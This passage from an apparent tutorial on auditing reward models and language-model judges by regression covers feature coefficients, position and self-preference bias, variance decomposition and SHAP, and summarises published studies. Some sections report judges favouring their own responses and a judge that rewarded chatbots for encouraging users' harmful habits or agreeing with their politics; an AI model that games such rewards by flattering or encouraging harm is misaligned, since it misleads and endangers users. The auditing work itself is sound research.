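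Ratings bunched at the top of the scale are a bigger concern. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate responses from 1 to 5, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses. So they used the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, a judge that puts 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4 has an expected rating of 4.6. Expected ratings separate many responses that would otherwise tie and are better suited to a linear equation, but computing them requires access to the judge's output probabilities.

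For choices between two responses, A and B, the right form is logistic regression:

log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = p + b₁(x₁ of A − x₁ of B) + b₂(x₂ of A − x₂ of B) + …

The prompt effect cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If A is always shown first, the constant p measures any preference for the first position. Apart from this constant, the equation is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward. A coefficient of 0.5 means that one extra unit of the feature raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 62%. The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses a similar equation to correct for length.

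### Step 4: Add terms for the producing model and the position

If several models wrote the responses, the equation can include a constant for each one. Chen and colleagues did this, and added constants for the position in which the screen displayed each response:

s = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + m + p + e

Here m depends on the model that wrote the response, and p depends on the response's position. In the data, the model and position terms alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%.

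A reward model does not receive the name of the model that wrote a response. Any difference between two producing models in the equation must therefore come from the text, for example because one model is more accurate in ways that the features miss. Including m removes each producing model's average advantage from the feature coefficients. But to explain why one producing model scores higher than another, the analyst should compare the estimates of m with and without the features, since length or formatting may mediate the difference.

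A judge may recognise or prefer its own writing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added one term for responses the judge had written and another for responses by other models from the same company's family. They also included a human score for each response, because otherwise a judge that wrote better answers would have looked biased. Even with these scores included, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own responses higher than the equation predicted for equally good responses by others.

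Position matters only when the grader sees several responses together, but its effect can be very large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two judges to compare a model's responses with those of lightly retrained versions of it. The judges gave the same verdict in both orders on at most 27% of prompts. If the audit set always listed one model first, the analyst could not separate a preference for that model from a preference for the first position. The analyst can avoid this problem by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results, or by randomizing the order and including p in the equation.

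When there are several graders, the analyst can let the coefficients differ between them. Dubois and colleagues, who illustrate their methods on simulated data, give each grader its own length coefficient but assume that these coefficients cluster around a common average. This assumption makes the estimates more stable for graders with few judgements.

### Step 5: Fit the equation and examine the remainder

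A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so whatever the regression leaves unexplained comes from unmeasured features or the wrong form of equation, not chance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski re-scored responses with three reward models on a different type of graphics processor and at higher numerical precision, the new rewards correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

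The unexplained part is usually large. The same researchers predicted rewards from text features and embeddings of the responses with four methods, including flexible ones such as neural networks. On prompts left out of the fitting, the methods explained only 7% to 35% of the variance. One likely reason is that much of a reward depends on how well the response fits the prompt, which a description of the response alone cannot capture. When the researchers also scored responses under other prompts, whether a response was paired with its own prompt affected the reward 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was.

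An analyst can find new features to try by reading the responses with the largest remainders. If the responses that score far above the prediction all contain worked examples, for instance, the presence of worked examples is a candidate feature. The analyst should test it on fresh prompts, since any pattern found this way may be a coincidence.

When a judge samples its answers, averaging several independent ratings of each response divides the noise variance by the number of ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response ten times with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and used the mean.

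Repeated ratings also show how much of the remainder is noise. Suppose the remainder has a variance of 0.40 when the outcome is a single rating, and repeated ratings of the same response have a variance of 0.15. The other 0.25 is due to missing features or the wrong form, and averaging will not remove it. Setting the judge to always give its most probable rating would eliminate the randomness, but a 5 with a probability of 51% would then look the same as a 5 with a probability of 99%.

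Noise in the scores lowers the R squared of a linear regression and makes the coefficient estimates less precise, but it does not bias them.

### Step 6: Compute standard errors and allow for multiple tests

A standard error measures how much a coefficient would typically vary if the analyst repeated the audit with new prompts and responses. It is useful even when the reward model is deterministic, because the audit set is only a sample. About 95% of the time, the interval two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the value that unlimited similar data would give.

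The usual formula for standard errors assumes that each response provides independent evidence, but responses to the same prompt often don't. If a grader rewards length more for some prompts than for others, the errors for responses to the same prompt will share a pattern. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating the prompt, not the response, as the independent unit. Alternatively, the analyst can bootstrap by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, refitting the equation each time and measuring how much the coefficients vary.

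When people supply the scores, ratings from the same person are all likely to reflect that person's tastes. Chen and colleagues had 1,396 participants, with an average of 5.7 conversations each, and clustered by participant. Each conversation belonged to one participant, so this also accounted for any dependence within a conversation.

An audit with many features will produce some false findings by chance. If 20 features have no relation to the score, testing each at the 5% level will flag one on average. Revel and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With one test for each of the 19 features they labelled, a p-value (the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero) would have to be below 0.0026. Chen and colleagues used the Holm correction, which gives the same protection but misses fewer real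 effects. It compares the smallest of 19 p-values with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

In a very large audit set, even trivial coefficients pass these tests. Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter. They mention a common convention that treats standardised effects between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible.

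### Step 7: Test the equation on new prompts

A regression with many features can fit chance patterns in the audit set. To check for this, the analyst fits the equation on some prompts and uses it to predict scores on others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted each prompt's mean reward from an embedding of the prompt. Their predictions explained 38% to 53% of the variance on the prompts used for fitting, but only 7% to 31% on new ones.

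The split must keep all responses to the same prompt, or to near-duplicate prompts, on the same side. HelpSteer2's validation set has 519 prompts but only 509 different opening messages once capitalization and spacing are ignored, so the researchers grouped the repeats. The analyst has no estimate of the prompt effect for a new prompt, so to test the equation fairly, the analyst should check how well it predicts the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

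One simple measure is the share of pairs that the equation orders correctly, which would be 50% by guessing. Chen and colleagues' linear equation ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly for participants whose ratings were not used to fit it. A logistic regression on pairs did 0.35 percentage points better, and a more flexible method allowing for curves and interactions did 1.11 points better, so the linear form lost little accuracy in this case.

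The same test can show whether a feature is worth including. The analyst fits the equation with and without the feature and compares how accurately each version predicts scores on new prompts. A feature that does not improve the predictions may still affect the score if it is rare or overlaps heavily with other features.

### Fitting the running example

Suppose an analyst of the simulated grader's scores measures each response's length and use of lists, but not its substance. The scores are continuous and already free of prompt effects, so linear regression is suitable.

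Least squares chooses coefficients that reproduce the correlation of each feature with the score. For length, this correlation is the length coefficient plus the list coefficient times the correlation of 0.5 between the two features. The same reasoning applies to lists, which gives two equations:

b_L + 0.5 b_B = 0.55

0.5 b_L + b_B = 0.38

The solution is b_L = 0.48 and b_B = 0.14, so the fitted equation is:

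score = 0.48 L + 0.14 B + remainder

R squared is the sum of each coefficient times that feature's correlation with the score, or 0.48 × 0.55 + 0.14 × 0.38 = 0.317. Of the remaining variance of 0.683, 0.414 is noise in the simulation and 0.269 comes from differences in substance that length and lists do not predict.

With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, both coefficients have a standard error of about 0.017. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.51 for length and 0.11 to 0.17 for lists, and neither contains the true weight. More data would narrow the intervals around the same wrong values. The equation would still pass the test on new prompts from the same source, with an R squared again close to 0.317.

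## Reporting how much each feature explains

The equation with length and lists has an R squared of 0.317. Readers of an audit will want to know how much of that comes from length and how much from lists. Statisticians have proposed many ways to split the total. These methods agree when the features are uncorrelated but can differ a lot when the features are correlated.

### Five measures

The size of a raw coefficient depends on the feature's unit. If each extra word adds 0.001 to a reward, the coefficient is 0.001 per word but 0.1 per 100 words, so an analyst can't directly compare it with the coefficient of a yes/no flag.

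The standardised coefficient is the raw coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature and divided by that of the score, which removes the units. If responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words in length and 0.4 in reward, a raw coefficient of 0.001 per word gives a standardised coefficient of 0.001 × 80 / 0.4 = 0.2. But this value depends on the audit set. If the standard deviation of length were only 8 words, it would fall to about 0.02, even with the same reward model. Grömping (2015) calls this rescaling artificial in *Variable importance in regression models*, a review of the field.

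The other three measures are amounts of R squared. One is the R squared of an equation containing only that feature. Another is the R squared that the feature adds when all the others are already in the equation. The third is the average R squared that the feature adds over all possible orders of entry. Length explains 0.303 if it enters first and adds 0.173 if it enters after lists, so its average over the two orders is 0.238.

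This average is called the LMG share, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. It is also the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds to every possible team. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) describes how researchers in separate fields kept reinventing it under new names.

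The running example uses standardised variables, so its raw coefficients, 0.48 for length and 0.14 for lists, are also its standardised coefficients. The table gives their squares, which can be compared with amounts of R squared.

| Measure | Length | Lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared standardised coefficient | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.250 |
| R squared alone | 0.303 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| R squared added last | 0.173 | 0.015 | 0.188 |
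| Average over orders | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.317 |

If length and lists were uncorrelated, all four rows would be identical. Because their correlation is 0.5, the two features explain some of the same variation in the scores. The "alone" row counts that overlap twice and sums to more than the total of 0.317, while the "added last" row leaves it out and sums to less. Only the averages sum to the total, apart from rounding.

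The averages divide the overlap in a particular way. For two standardised features with coefficients b₁ and b₂ and correlation r, the explained variance is b₁² + b₂² + 2b₁b₂r. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), derives the share of the first feature:

b₁² + b₁b₂r + ½(b₂² − b₁²)r²

For length, this is 0.230 + 0.034 − 0.026 = 0.238. The middle term gives each feature half of their joint contribution. The last term transfers 0.026 from length, which has the larger coefficient, to lists. The transfer grows with the correlation, and two perfectly correlated features get equal shares regardless of their coefficients.

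R squared is the sum of each feature's coefficient times its correlation with the score, and these products could also serve as shares, giving 0.264 for length and 0.053 for lists. But the products can be negative. If a grader gave length a weight of −0.1 and substance a weight of 0.6, and the two had a correlation of 0.5, length would still have a correlation of 0.2 with the score, because long answers tend to contain more substance. Length's share would then be −0.02. Grömping rejects the measure for this reason, but its defenders treat negative products as a sign that something needs investigating.

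### Every share depends on the list of features

If the analyst also measures substance, R squared rises to 0.586. The three features can enter the regression in six orders. Length adds 0.303 to R squared in the two orders where it comes first, 0.173 where it comes second, after lists, 0.046 where it comes second, after substance, and 0.025 in the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is 0.145.

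| Feature | Added first | Added second (average) | Added last | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.303 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Lists | 0.144 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| Substance | 0.533 | 0.347 | 0.269 | 0.383 |

The grader and the responses are the same as before, but length's averaged share has fallen from 0.238 to 0.145 and its last-added share from 0.173 to 0.025, because the regression now attributes to substance much of the variance it had attributed to length. The change looks bigger in percentages of the explained variance, which some software also prints, where length falls from 75% to 25%. A statement such as "length explains 24% of the variance" is therefore incomplete without the list of features in the equation.

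A feature's reported share also needs a denominator. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish a feature's share of what the model explains from its share of what a perfect model would explain. A feature that accounts for 75% of the explained variance is unimportant if R squared is 0.02. For rewards, the analyst must also state whether the variance includes differences between prompts. The 0.238 for length is a share of the variance within prompts. If differences between prompts made up half of all the variance in rewards, the same result would be 0.119 of the total.

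Adding a feature can change the shares even if it contains no new information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a feature that exactly duplicates another. The proof concerns shares of a single prediction, but the same algebra works for R squared. Suppose an analyst adds a token count that is perfectly correlated with the word count to the running example, with substance still left out of the regression. Each count gets a share of 0.130, so length looks much less important than it did with its original share of 0.238. But the two counts together get 0.259, and the share of lists drops from 0.080 to 0.058. An analyst can avoid this by entering near-duplicates as a single block, which is added to the equation all at once and gets one share.

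Dominance analysis compares two features in every equation that could contain either, which gives more detail than a single average. Luchman's *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (2024) distinguishes three levels. One feature completely dominates another if it adds more regardless of which other features are already in the equation. It conditionally dominates if it adds more on average at each position of entry, and generally dominates if it has the larger averaged share. In the running example, substance completely dominates length, and length completely dominates lists, so the ranking doesn't depend on averaging. Contributions can be less stable in real data. In Luchman's example, which predicts the fuel economy of cars, the type of transmission adds 0.40 to R squared if the equation already contains the number of carburettors, but only 0.03 if it contains the number of cylinders.

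Averaging over orders requires an R squared for every subset of the features. The 12 text features that Chen and colleagues used have 4,096 subsets, which is easy for linear regression. With 84 features the number of subsets has 26 digits, so the analyst has to estimate the averages from a random sample of them. Groemping, *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*, describes her R package relaimpo, which computes six measures of importance with bootstrap intervals. These intervals can be too narrow, and in some of her simulations they missed the true share up to twice as often as they should have.

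### Objections to averaging over orders

A feature that has no effect on the score can still get a share. If b₁ is zero, the formula above gives the first feature ½b₂²r², which is positive whenever the two features are correlated. Barry Feldman considered this a defect and designed an alternative that gives more weight to some orders than to others, so that a feature with a zero coefficient gets nothing. In the running example with two features, his method gives length 0.292 and lists 0.025, instead of 0.238 and 0.080. Both pairs sum to 0.317, up to rounding, and the data can't show which division is right.

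Grömping defends the equal weighting with two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression. The same argument applies to chatbot answers. Suppose worked examples don't affect the reward directly, but writers who include them cover more of the question. With substance in the equation, worked examples have a coefficient of zero, yet adding them would raise the reward. Now suppose thorough answers also tend to end with a polite closing line, which affects nothing. Its coefficient is zero too, and a share of zero would be correct. The regression results don't distinguish these cases, so Grömping considers the averaged share a reasonable compromise when the causal structure is unknown. In her simulations, Feldman's shares also varied more from sample to sample when the features were positively correlated, as features of text often are.

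Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, are more critical. They ask why anyone should care how much a feature adds to equations that predict badly because they leave out most of the important variables. They also object that a Shapley value has no plain meaning. If one feature's Shapley value is ten times another's, it isn't clear in what sense the feature is ten times as important. And they reject the claim that averaging solves the problem of correlated features. If the data contain a feature and nine perfect copies of it, each of the ten gets a tenth of the credit, even when only the original affects the outcome or only the copies do.

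They recommend dividing the last-added measure by the fraction of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the two-feature example, lists predict a quarter of the variance in length, so the result for length is 0.173 / 0.75 = 0.230, which is the square of its coefficient, 0.48. For a linear equation, their measure always equals the squared coefficient, so it can be calculated from the ordinary regression output.

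Grömping concludes in a 2015 review that none of the measures has a convincing theoretical basis, but some are useful for a rough assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. For an audit of a reward model, the coefficient in plain units is the better figure to lead with, because it has a definite meaning. An averaged share is useful if readers need parts that sum to the whole. Reporting the "alone" and "added last" figures next to it shows how much the share depends on overlap with other features.

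### Small shares and large shares

A rare feature can change the score a lot when it is present and still explain little of the variance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that when features are independent, each one's Shapley value is its squared coefficient times its variance. A yes/no flag present in a fraction p of responses has a variance of p(1 − p), which is small when the feature is rare. Suppose refusals lower the score by two standard deviations but make up 1% of the audit set. They explain 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 4%, of the variance. Length, scaled to have a variance of 1, would explain the same share with a coefficient of 0.2.

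Rare features can matter a great deal in training. If a reward model gives a large bonus for a phrase that appears in one response in a thousand, the phrase will explain almost none of the variance in the audit set. But a chatbot that produces the phrase during training may learn to use it in every answer.

A feature can also get a large share without having any causal effect on the score. Suppose a grader rewards only substance, with a weight of 0.6, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with substance. Length then gets 0.045 of the variance, an eighth of what the equation explains. If the correlation were 0.9, length would get about 40% of what the equation explains. In both cases, padding an answer would leave the score unchanged. Grömping adds that intervening on one feature may change its correlations with the others. For example, training a chatbot to write less could make it drop filler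 or substance, and the shares from the old responses don't show which.

### Shares for models that are not linear

A judge's choices between two responses call for logistic regression, which has no ordinary R squared. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend dividing a substitute that is based on how probable the fitted model makes the observed data. For two-way choices, this substitute equals McFadden's index, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average penalty to that of an equation without features. The penalty for each choice is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to it. If the judge has no preference for either position, the equation without features gives every choice a probability of 50% and has an average penalty of 0.693. If the features reduce this to 0.56, the index is 0.19. The index is 0 without features, never falls when the analyst adds one, and can't exceed 1,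 so its Shapley shares have a clear scale. But it doesn't measure variance, so the analyst shouldn't describe its shares as shares of variance.

For more flexible models, such as neural networks, analysts often use SHAP, which applies the Shapley rule to individual predictions. The SHAP values for one response sum to the difference between its predicted score and the average prediction. To compute them, the analyst has to decide what the model should predict when only some of the features are known. The interventional version fills in the other features at random, regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version uses values that typically occur with the known ones.

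The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values matters even for the two-feature equation. For a response that is two standard deviations longer than average for its prompt but one standard deviation below average in lists, the predicted score is 0.48 × 2 − 0.14 = 0.82. The interventional values are 0.96 for length and −0.14 for lists, which are the coefficients times the feature values. The conditional values are 1.15 and −0.33. Long responses usually have more lists, so the conditional values count the shortage of lists more heavily.

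Kumar and colleagues find problems with both versions. The conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses, as long as it is correlated with one the model does use. The interventional version tests the model on impossible inputs. For example, if the features include the word count, the number of hedges and the hedges per 100 words, it may require a prediction for a 400-word response with eight hedges and a rate of 0.5, although the rate would have to be 2. The resulting values then depend on how the model behaves far from any real data. Some popular SHAP programs define their values conditionally but compute the interventional version.

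SHAP values divide a model's predictions among its features and don't measure accuracy. A model whose predictions vary widely but are mostly wrong will have large SHAP values and a low R squared. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, the average size of a feature's SHAP values is therefore not a share of explained variance.

### An example with 84 features

Verhoeven and colleagues used SHAP to study which pairs of responses a reward model learns to rank correctly, and whether it does so by memorising them, rather than to explain the reward itself. For each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of the data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. For each pair, they then averaged the probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice, separately for the runs that had trained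 on the pair and the runs that had not.

They fitted a three-layer neural network to predict these two averages. Its inputs were the differences between the chosen and rejected responses on 84 features, plus information from the datasets about the users, how strongly they preferred their choice and, in PRISM, which model wrote each response. They measured R squared on held-out pairs.

| Outcome | PRISM | Community Alignment |
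|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of training pairs | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Correct ranking of unseen pairs | 0.52 | 0.38 |

These figures measure how well reliability can be predicted, so they don't mean that features of the text explain half of the variance in rewards. If a reward model favours long answers, it will rank a pair reliably when the user chose the longer response and unreliably when the user chose the shorter one, so a difference in length will predict reliability. Things outside the text can also predict reliability. The strength of the user's preference alone had an R squared of 0.36 in PRISM and 0.47 in Community Alignment for training pairs. The lower figure for unseen pairs in Community Alignment may partly reflect noise, since each average comes from only five runs.

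In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each response had the largest SHAP values on average, which must reflect differences in the style or quality of the models' responses. The length and complexity features, taken as a block, had an average SHAP size of 0.36 for unseen pairs and 0.15 for training pairs. The researchers conclude that reward models default to "longer is better" for unseen pairs and memorise the exceptions in their training data. A larger reward model from the same family gave similar results.

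Measures of importance can also differ widely for the same block. The length and complexity block had large SHAP values for unseen pairs but an R squared of 0.00 on its own. The block describing the conversation as a whole, including its type and the user's ratings, had an R squared of 0.22 on its own but an average SHAP size of only 0.06. Perhaps the network used length mainly in combination with other inputs, so that length moved the predictions a lot but predicted little without them.

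As expected, rare features, such as a response being in a language other than English or breaking safety rules, had almost no importance on average but large effects on the pairs where they occurred. The researchers therefore also ranked the features within each pair, counting a feature only when the two responses differed on it.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, and a result from Community Alignment shows why. Information about the user had the largest average SHAP values for unseen pairs in that dataset, mainly because the reward models did worse on choices by people with at most a secondary education, even though the models had no access to anyone's education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the apparent effect of education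 may come from how the dataset was collected.

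## What published decompositions have found

Researchers have fitted regressions like these to the scores of reward models, people and language-model judges. An early example is *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024). Verhoeven and colleagues cite it and SEAL for the method of regressing preferences on features that a language model has labelled. More recent studies report enough detail to compare their coefficients.

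### A reward model before and after training

SEAL, which Revel and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, compares two reward models built on the same 435-million-parameter network. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained the earlier one on question answering, summaries and instruction following. It had trained the later one on the same material plus the 160,800 Anthropic pairs, in which annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful response. Revel and colleagues then used those pairs as the audit set for both models. For the later model, the fitted equation begins:

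reward = pair constant + (2.09 × harmless) + (1.08 × helpful) + (0.81 × eloquent) + … + remainder

GPT-4 Turbo's labels are yes-or-no flags except for sentiment, which has one step from negative to neutral and another from neutral to positive. After removing features that the others predicted too well (measured by a statistic called variance inflation), the researchers report 15 coefficients. These are the ten most informative:

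| Label | Before training on the pairs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Presents itself as human | −0.92 | −0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Training reversed the signs of the coefficients for the labels most closely related to harm. The earlier model gave harmless texts lower rewards than harmful ones with the same other labels, and the later model gave them much higher rewards. The coefficient for eloquence fell by more than a third. Both models' rewards span about 14 points, so a stretched reward scale can't explain these changes. The share of pairs that the model ranked the same way as the annotators rose from 57% to 74%.

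The change in a coefficient is better evidence than its level because both models scored the same texts with the same labels, so any labelling mistakes are the same in both columns. Missing features are still a problem if training changed how the model rewards them. Length is the most important feature missing from the labels. If eloquent answers tend to be longer, the coefficient of 0.81 includes some reward for length, and part of the fall from 1.40 could be a fall in that reward.

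GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of the preferred responses coherent and 80% of the rejected ones, so annotators tended to choose coherent text. The negative coefficient for coherence (−0.38) is probably not a cause for concern. It compares coherent responses with incoherent ones that received the same labels for everything else, and such incoherent responses are unusual because incoherent text is rarely helpful or eloquent.

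The helpfulness and harmlessness labels were the same for both responses in 73% of pairs, so their coefficients come from the other 27%, or about 43,000 pairs. The labeller called 5.8% of preferred and 10.5% of rejected responses harmful, so at most 16.3% of pairs can differ on harmlessness. The figure of 2.09 describes pairs in which one response is plainly harmful and the other isn't.

A label with a large coefficient may not matter much overall if it rarely differs between preferred and rejected responses. A label's contribution to the average reward gap between the two is its coefficient multiplied by the difference in how often they have the label. This is 2.09 × 0.047 = 0.10 for harmlessness and 1.08 × 0.079 = 0.09 for helpfulness, so the two labels contribute about equally even though the coefficient for harmlessness is nearly twice as large.

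The later model had also trained on the pairs used to audit it. Some of its rewards may therefore reflect annotators' choices it had memorised, and new responses could give different coefficients. It still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues found that these errors were more common when the rejected response was helpful, harmless, eloquent or a refusal, all of which have positive coefficients. They suspect that some of the annotators' choices were noisy.

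### The rewriting test in SEAL

Revel and colleagues also had Mistral 7B, a small open model, reword a random 1% of the pairs, with instructions to alter only vocabulary and grammar. They labelled the new versions and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same. The later reward model agreed with the annotators on 71% of the rewritten pairs.

The researchers next fitted an equation to predict which pairs the model ranked correctly before the rewriting but not after. Of the changes in coherence, eloquence and sentiment, only sentiment was statistically significant, although eloquence had a slightly larger coefficient than sentiment in the main regression. The odds of a reversal were 1.13 times as high if the preferred response had become less positive, and about 1.10 times as high if the rejected response had become more positive.

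The two results are compatible because the main regression measures points of reward, while the rewriting test measures whether the order of two responses reversed. If the preferred response loses 0.81 points, the order reverses if it was ahead by 0.5, but the test records no change if it was ahead by 1.5. A regression of the change in reward on the change in labels would have been easier to compare with the original coefficients.

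The test was also small, with at most 1,608 pairs. The 95% interval for the effect of a preferred response becoming less eloquent runs from about −0.08 to 0.14. This range includes 0.12, the estimate for sentiment, so eloquence may matter as much as sentiment.

Even the factor of 1.13 is doubtful. The paper describes a logistic regression, but the p-value for sentiment implies a standard error of about 0.04. A logistic regression on 1,608 pairs cannot give a standard error below 0.10 for a yes/no change, whereas a linear regression could. If the researchers used a linear regression, the coefficient of 0.12 means that reversals became 12 percentage points more common, a much larger effect.

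### What people reward

Developers train reward models to reproduce people's choices, so a positive coefficient for length does not by itself show that a reward model is faulty. People may also rate longer answers higher, and the model may have learned this correctly. Human ratings are therefore the natural comparison. If the reward model rewards a feature more than people do, something went wrong in training. If the two agree but the developer doesn't want chatbots to have the feature, the problem is in the ratings, and a more accurate reward model would not fix it.

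Chen and colleagues provide the human side of this comparison. They analysed PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 responses by 21 chatbots to the opening prompts of 7,978 conversations. Six of their twelve text features had these coefficients, in points on the 100-point rating scale per standard deviation of the feature:

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 0.31 |
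| Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.19 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.20 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 0.19 |
| Coherence (few defects) | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 | 0.16 |

These effects are modest, since the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The model that produced the response and the response's position on the screen give an R squared of 0.195, and the twelve features together add 0.061. The seven features designed to match qualities in the PRISM survey, such as factuality, add 0.031 if they enter before the other five and 0.025 if they enter after them. The other five, which include length and lists, add 0.036 if they enter before the seven and 0.030 if they enter after them. The order makes little difference because the two groups overlap little.

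The order of entry matters more for the producing models, because their constants entered the regression before any text feature. The 0.061 is therefore the share that the text features added after those constants, and averaging over different orders might give the text features a larger share.

Length, similarity to the prompt, refusals and coherence all mattered less in later turns, where people compared two samples from the same chatbot. The coefficient for length fell to 1.84, and the other three shrank to between 30% and 53% of their earlier size but kept their signs. Weights from the opening prompts picked the preferred sample in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The smaller coefficients are the more relevant benchmark for a developer who trains one chatbot by comparing its own samples.

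The weight people give a feature also depends on the conversation. The length coefficient was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. The penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics, where people may have considered a refusal more reasonable.

The coefficients also vary between people. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average length coefficient was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these personal coefficients follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about 9% of people give longer answers lower ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't match both the people who prefer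 longer answers and those who prefer shorter ones.

The results also come from a narrow range of responses. PRISM dates from late 2023, limited how long responses could be, and has a median response of 57 words. People who prefer 100 words to 50 may not prefer 1,000 to 500. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of accuracy either, so some of the effect they attribute to length may be due to substance.

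Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models they trained on the same dataset gave higher rewards to responses from particular chatbots, broadly the ones that people preferred. When a participant had rejected a response from one of these chatbots, the reward models often ranked the pair wrongly, especially if the pair was not in the training data. They were more reliable when the participant had chosen a response that complied with the request over one that didn't, which fits people's dislike of refusals. These results don't show whether the reward models gave length more or less weight than people did, because they concern the models' reliability.

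### What a judge rewards when it simulates a user

Eshuijs and colleagues decomposed the scores of a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted how a particular user would rate a response from 1 to 10. The researchers used these predictions as rewards to train 11 small chatbots in three settings. In Therapy Talk, a patient describes a continuing problem such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, someone is considering a harmful habit for the first time, and in Political QA, someone asks about a political issue.

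The regression covers 15,636 responses to users who wanted encouragement or agreement. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each response a harm score. In the two advice settings, this measured how far the response encouraged the harmful behaviour, and in Political QA it measured how far the response took the user's side. The researchers fitted this equation separately for each setting:

reward = constant + (coefficient × harm score) + (coefficients × nine text features) + remainder

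| Setting | R squared, harm score alone | R squared, with text features |
|---|---|---|
| Political QA | 0.652 | 0.698 |
| Action Advice | 0.291 | 0.477 |
| Therapy Talk | 0.054 | 0.241 |

The R squared of 65% in Political QA mainly shows that two language models gave similar answers to nearly the same question. The judge's instructions said that the user prefers responses that match their ideology, and the harm score measures how well responses match it.

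The chatbots may have produced fewer harmful responses in Therapy Talk, so the 5% there doesn't show that the judge ignored encouragement of harm. In a sample of 50 responses per setting, the average harm score, converted to a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.7 in Therapy Talk and 2.5 in Action Advice. Eshuijs and colleagues give the same warning and say their coefficients show what the judge rewarded among the responses these chatbots happened to write.

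The standard deviation of the rewards also differed, at 2.73 points in Political QA and 0.91 in Therapy Talk. In a regression with only one feature, the size of the standardised coefficient is the square root of R squared, so it is 0.81 for Political QA and 0.23 for Therapy Talk. An increase of one standard deviation in the harm score therefore goes with 2.2 points more reward in Political QA and 0.2 points more in Therapy Talk. Calculating how much the judge rewarded each extra point of harm would also require the standard deviation of the harm score in each setting.

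Hedging had the largest coefficient of any text feature in both advice settings, and in Therapy Talk its coefficient was larger than that of the harm score. Hedging and advice to see a professional were associated with lower rewards, while asking the user questions was associated with higher rewards. The hedging measure counts phrases such as "important to" and "before making", but also "such as" and "lead to", so it partly reflects a general explanatory style.

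In Political QA, refusal had the most negative coefficient of any text feature, followed by hedging. Words like "however" were associated with higher rewards, though the researchers had expected balanced answers to displease these users. When they read the responses, they found that many mentioned the opposing view only to explain why the user was right.

The penalty for refusals may come partly from the judge's instructions, which in both advice settings included a line saying that the user "hates responses that refuse to engage with them". The Political QA instructions had no such line, so the penalty there reflects the judge's own estimate of what the user would want.

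The equation has no prompt effects, so its coefficients partly reflect differences between prompts. Its R squared also can't be compared with the PRISM figures, which cover only the variance within conversations. Another judge might produce different coefficients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also predicted the users' ratings for a sample of responses, and the rank correlation between its predictions and Llama's was only 0.57, compared with 0.83 between the two evaluators' harm scores.

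### Regressing the gap between judges and people

Instead of comparing separate regressions, an analyst can regress the disagreement between a judge and people directly. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that each response has an underlying human score and that the judge's underlying score is related to it as follows:

judge's score = (β × human score) + (γ₁ × feature 1) + (γ₂ × feature 2) + …

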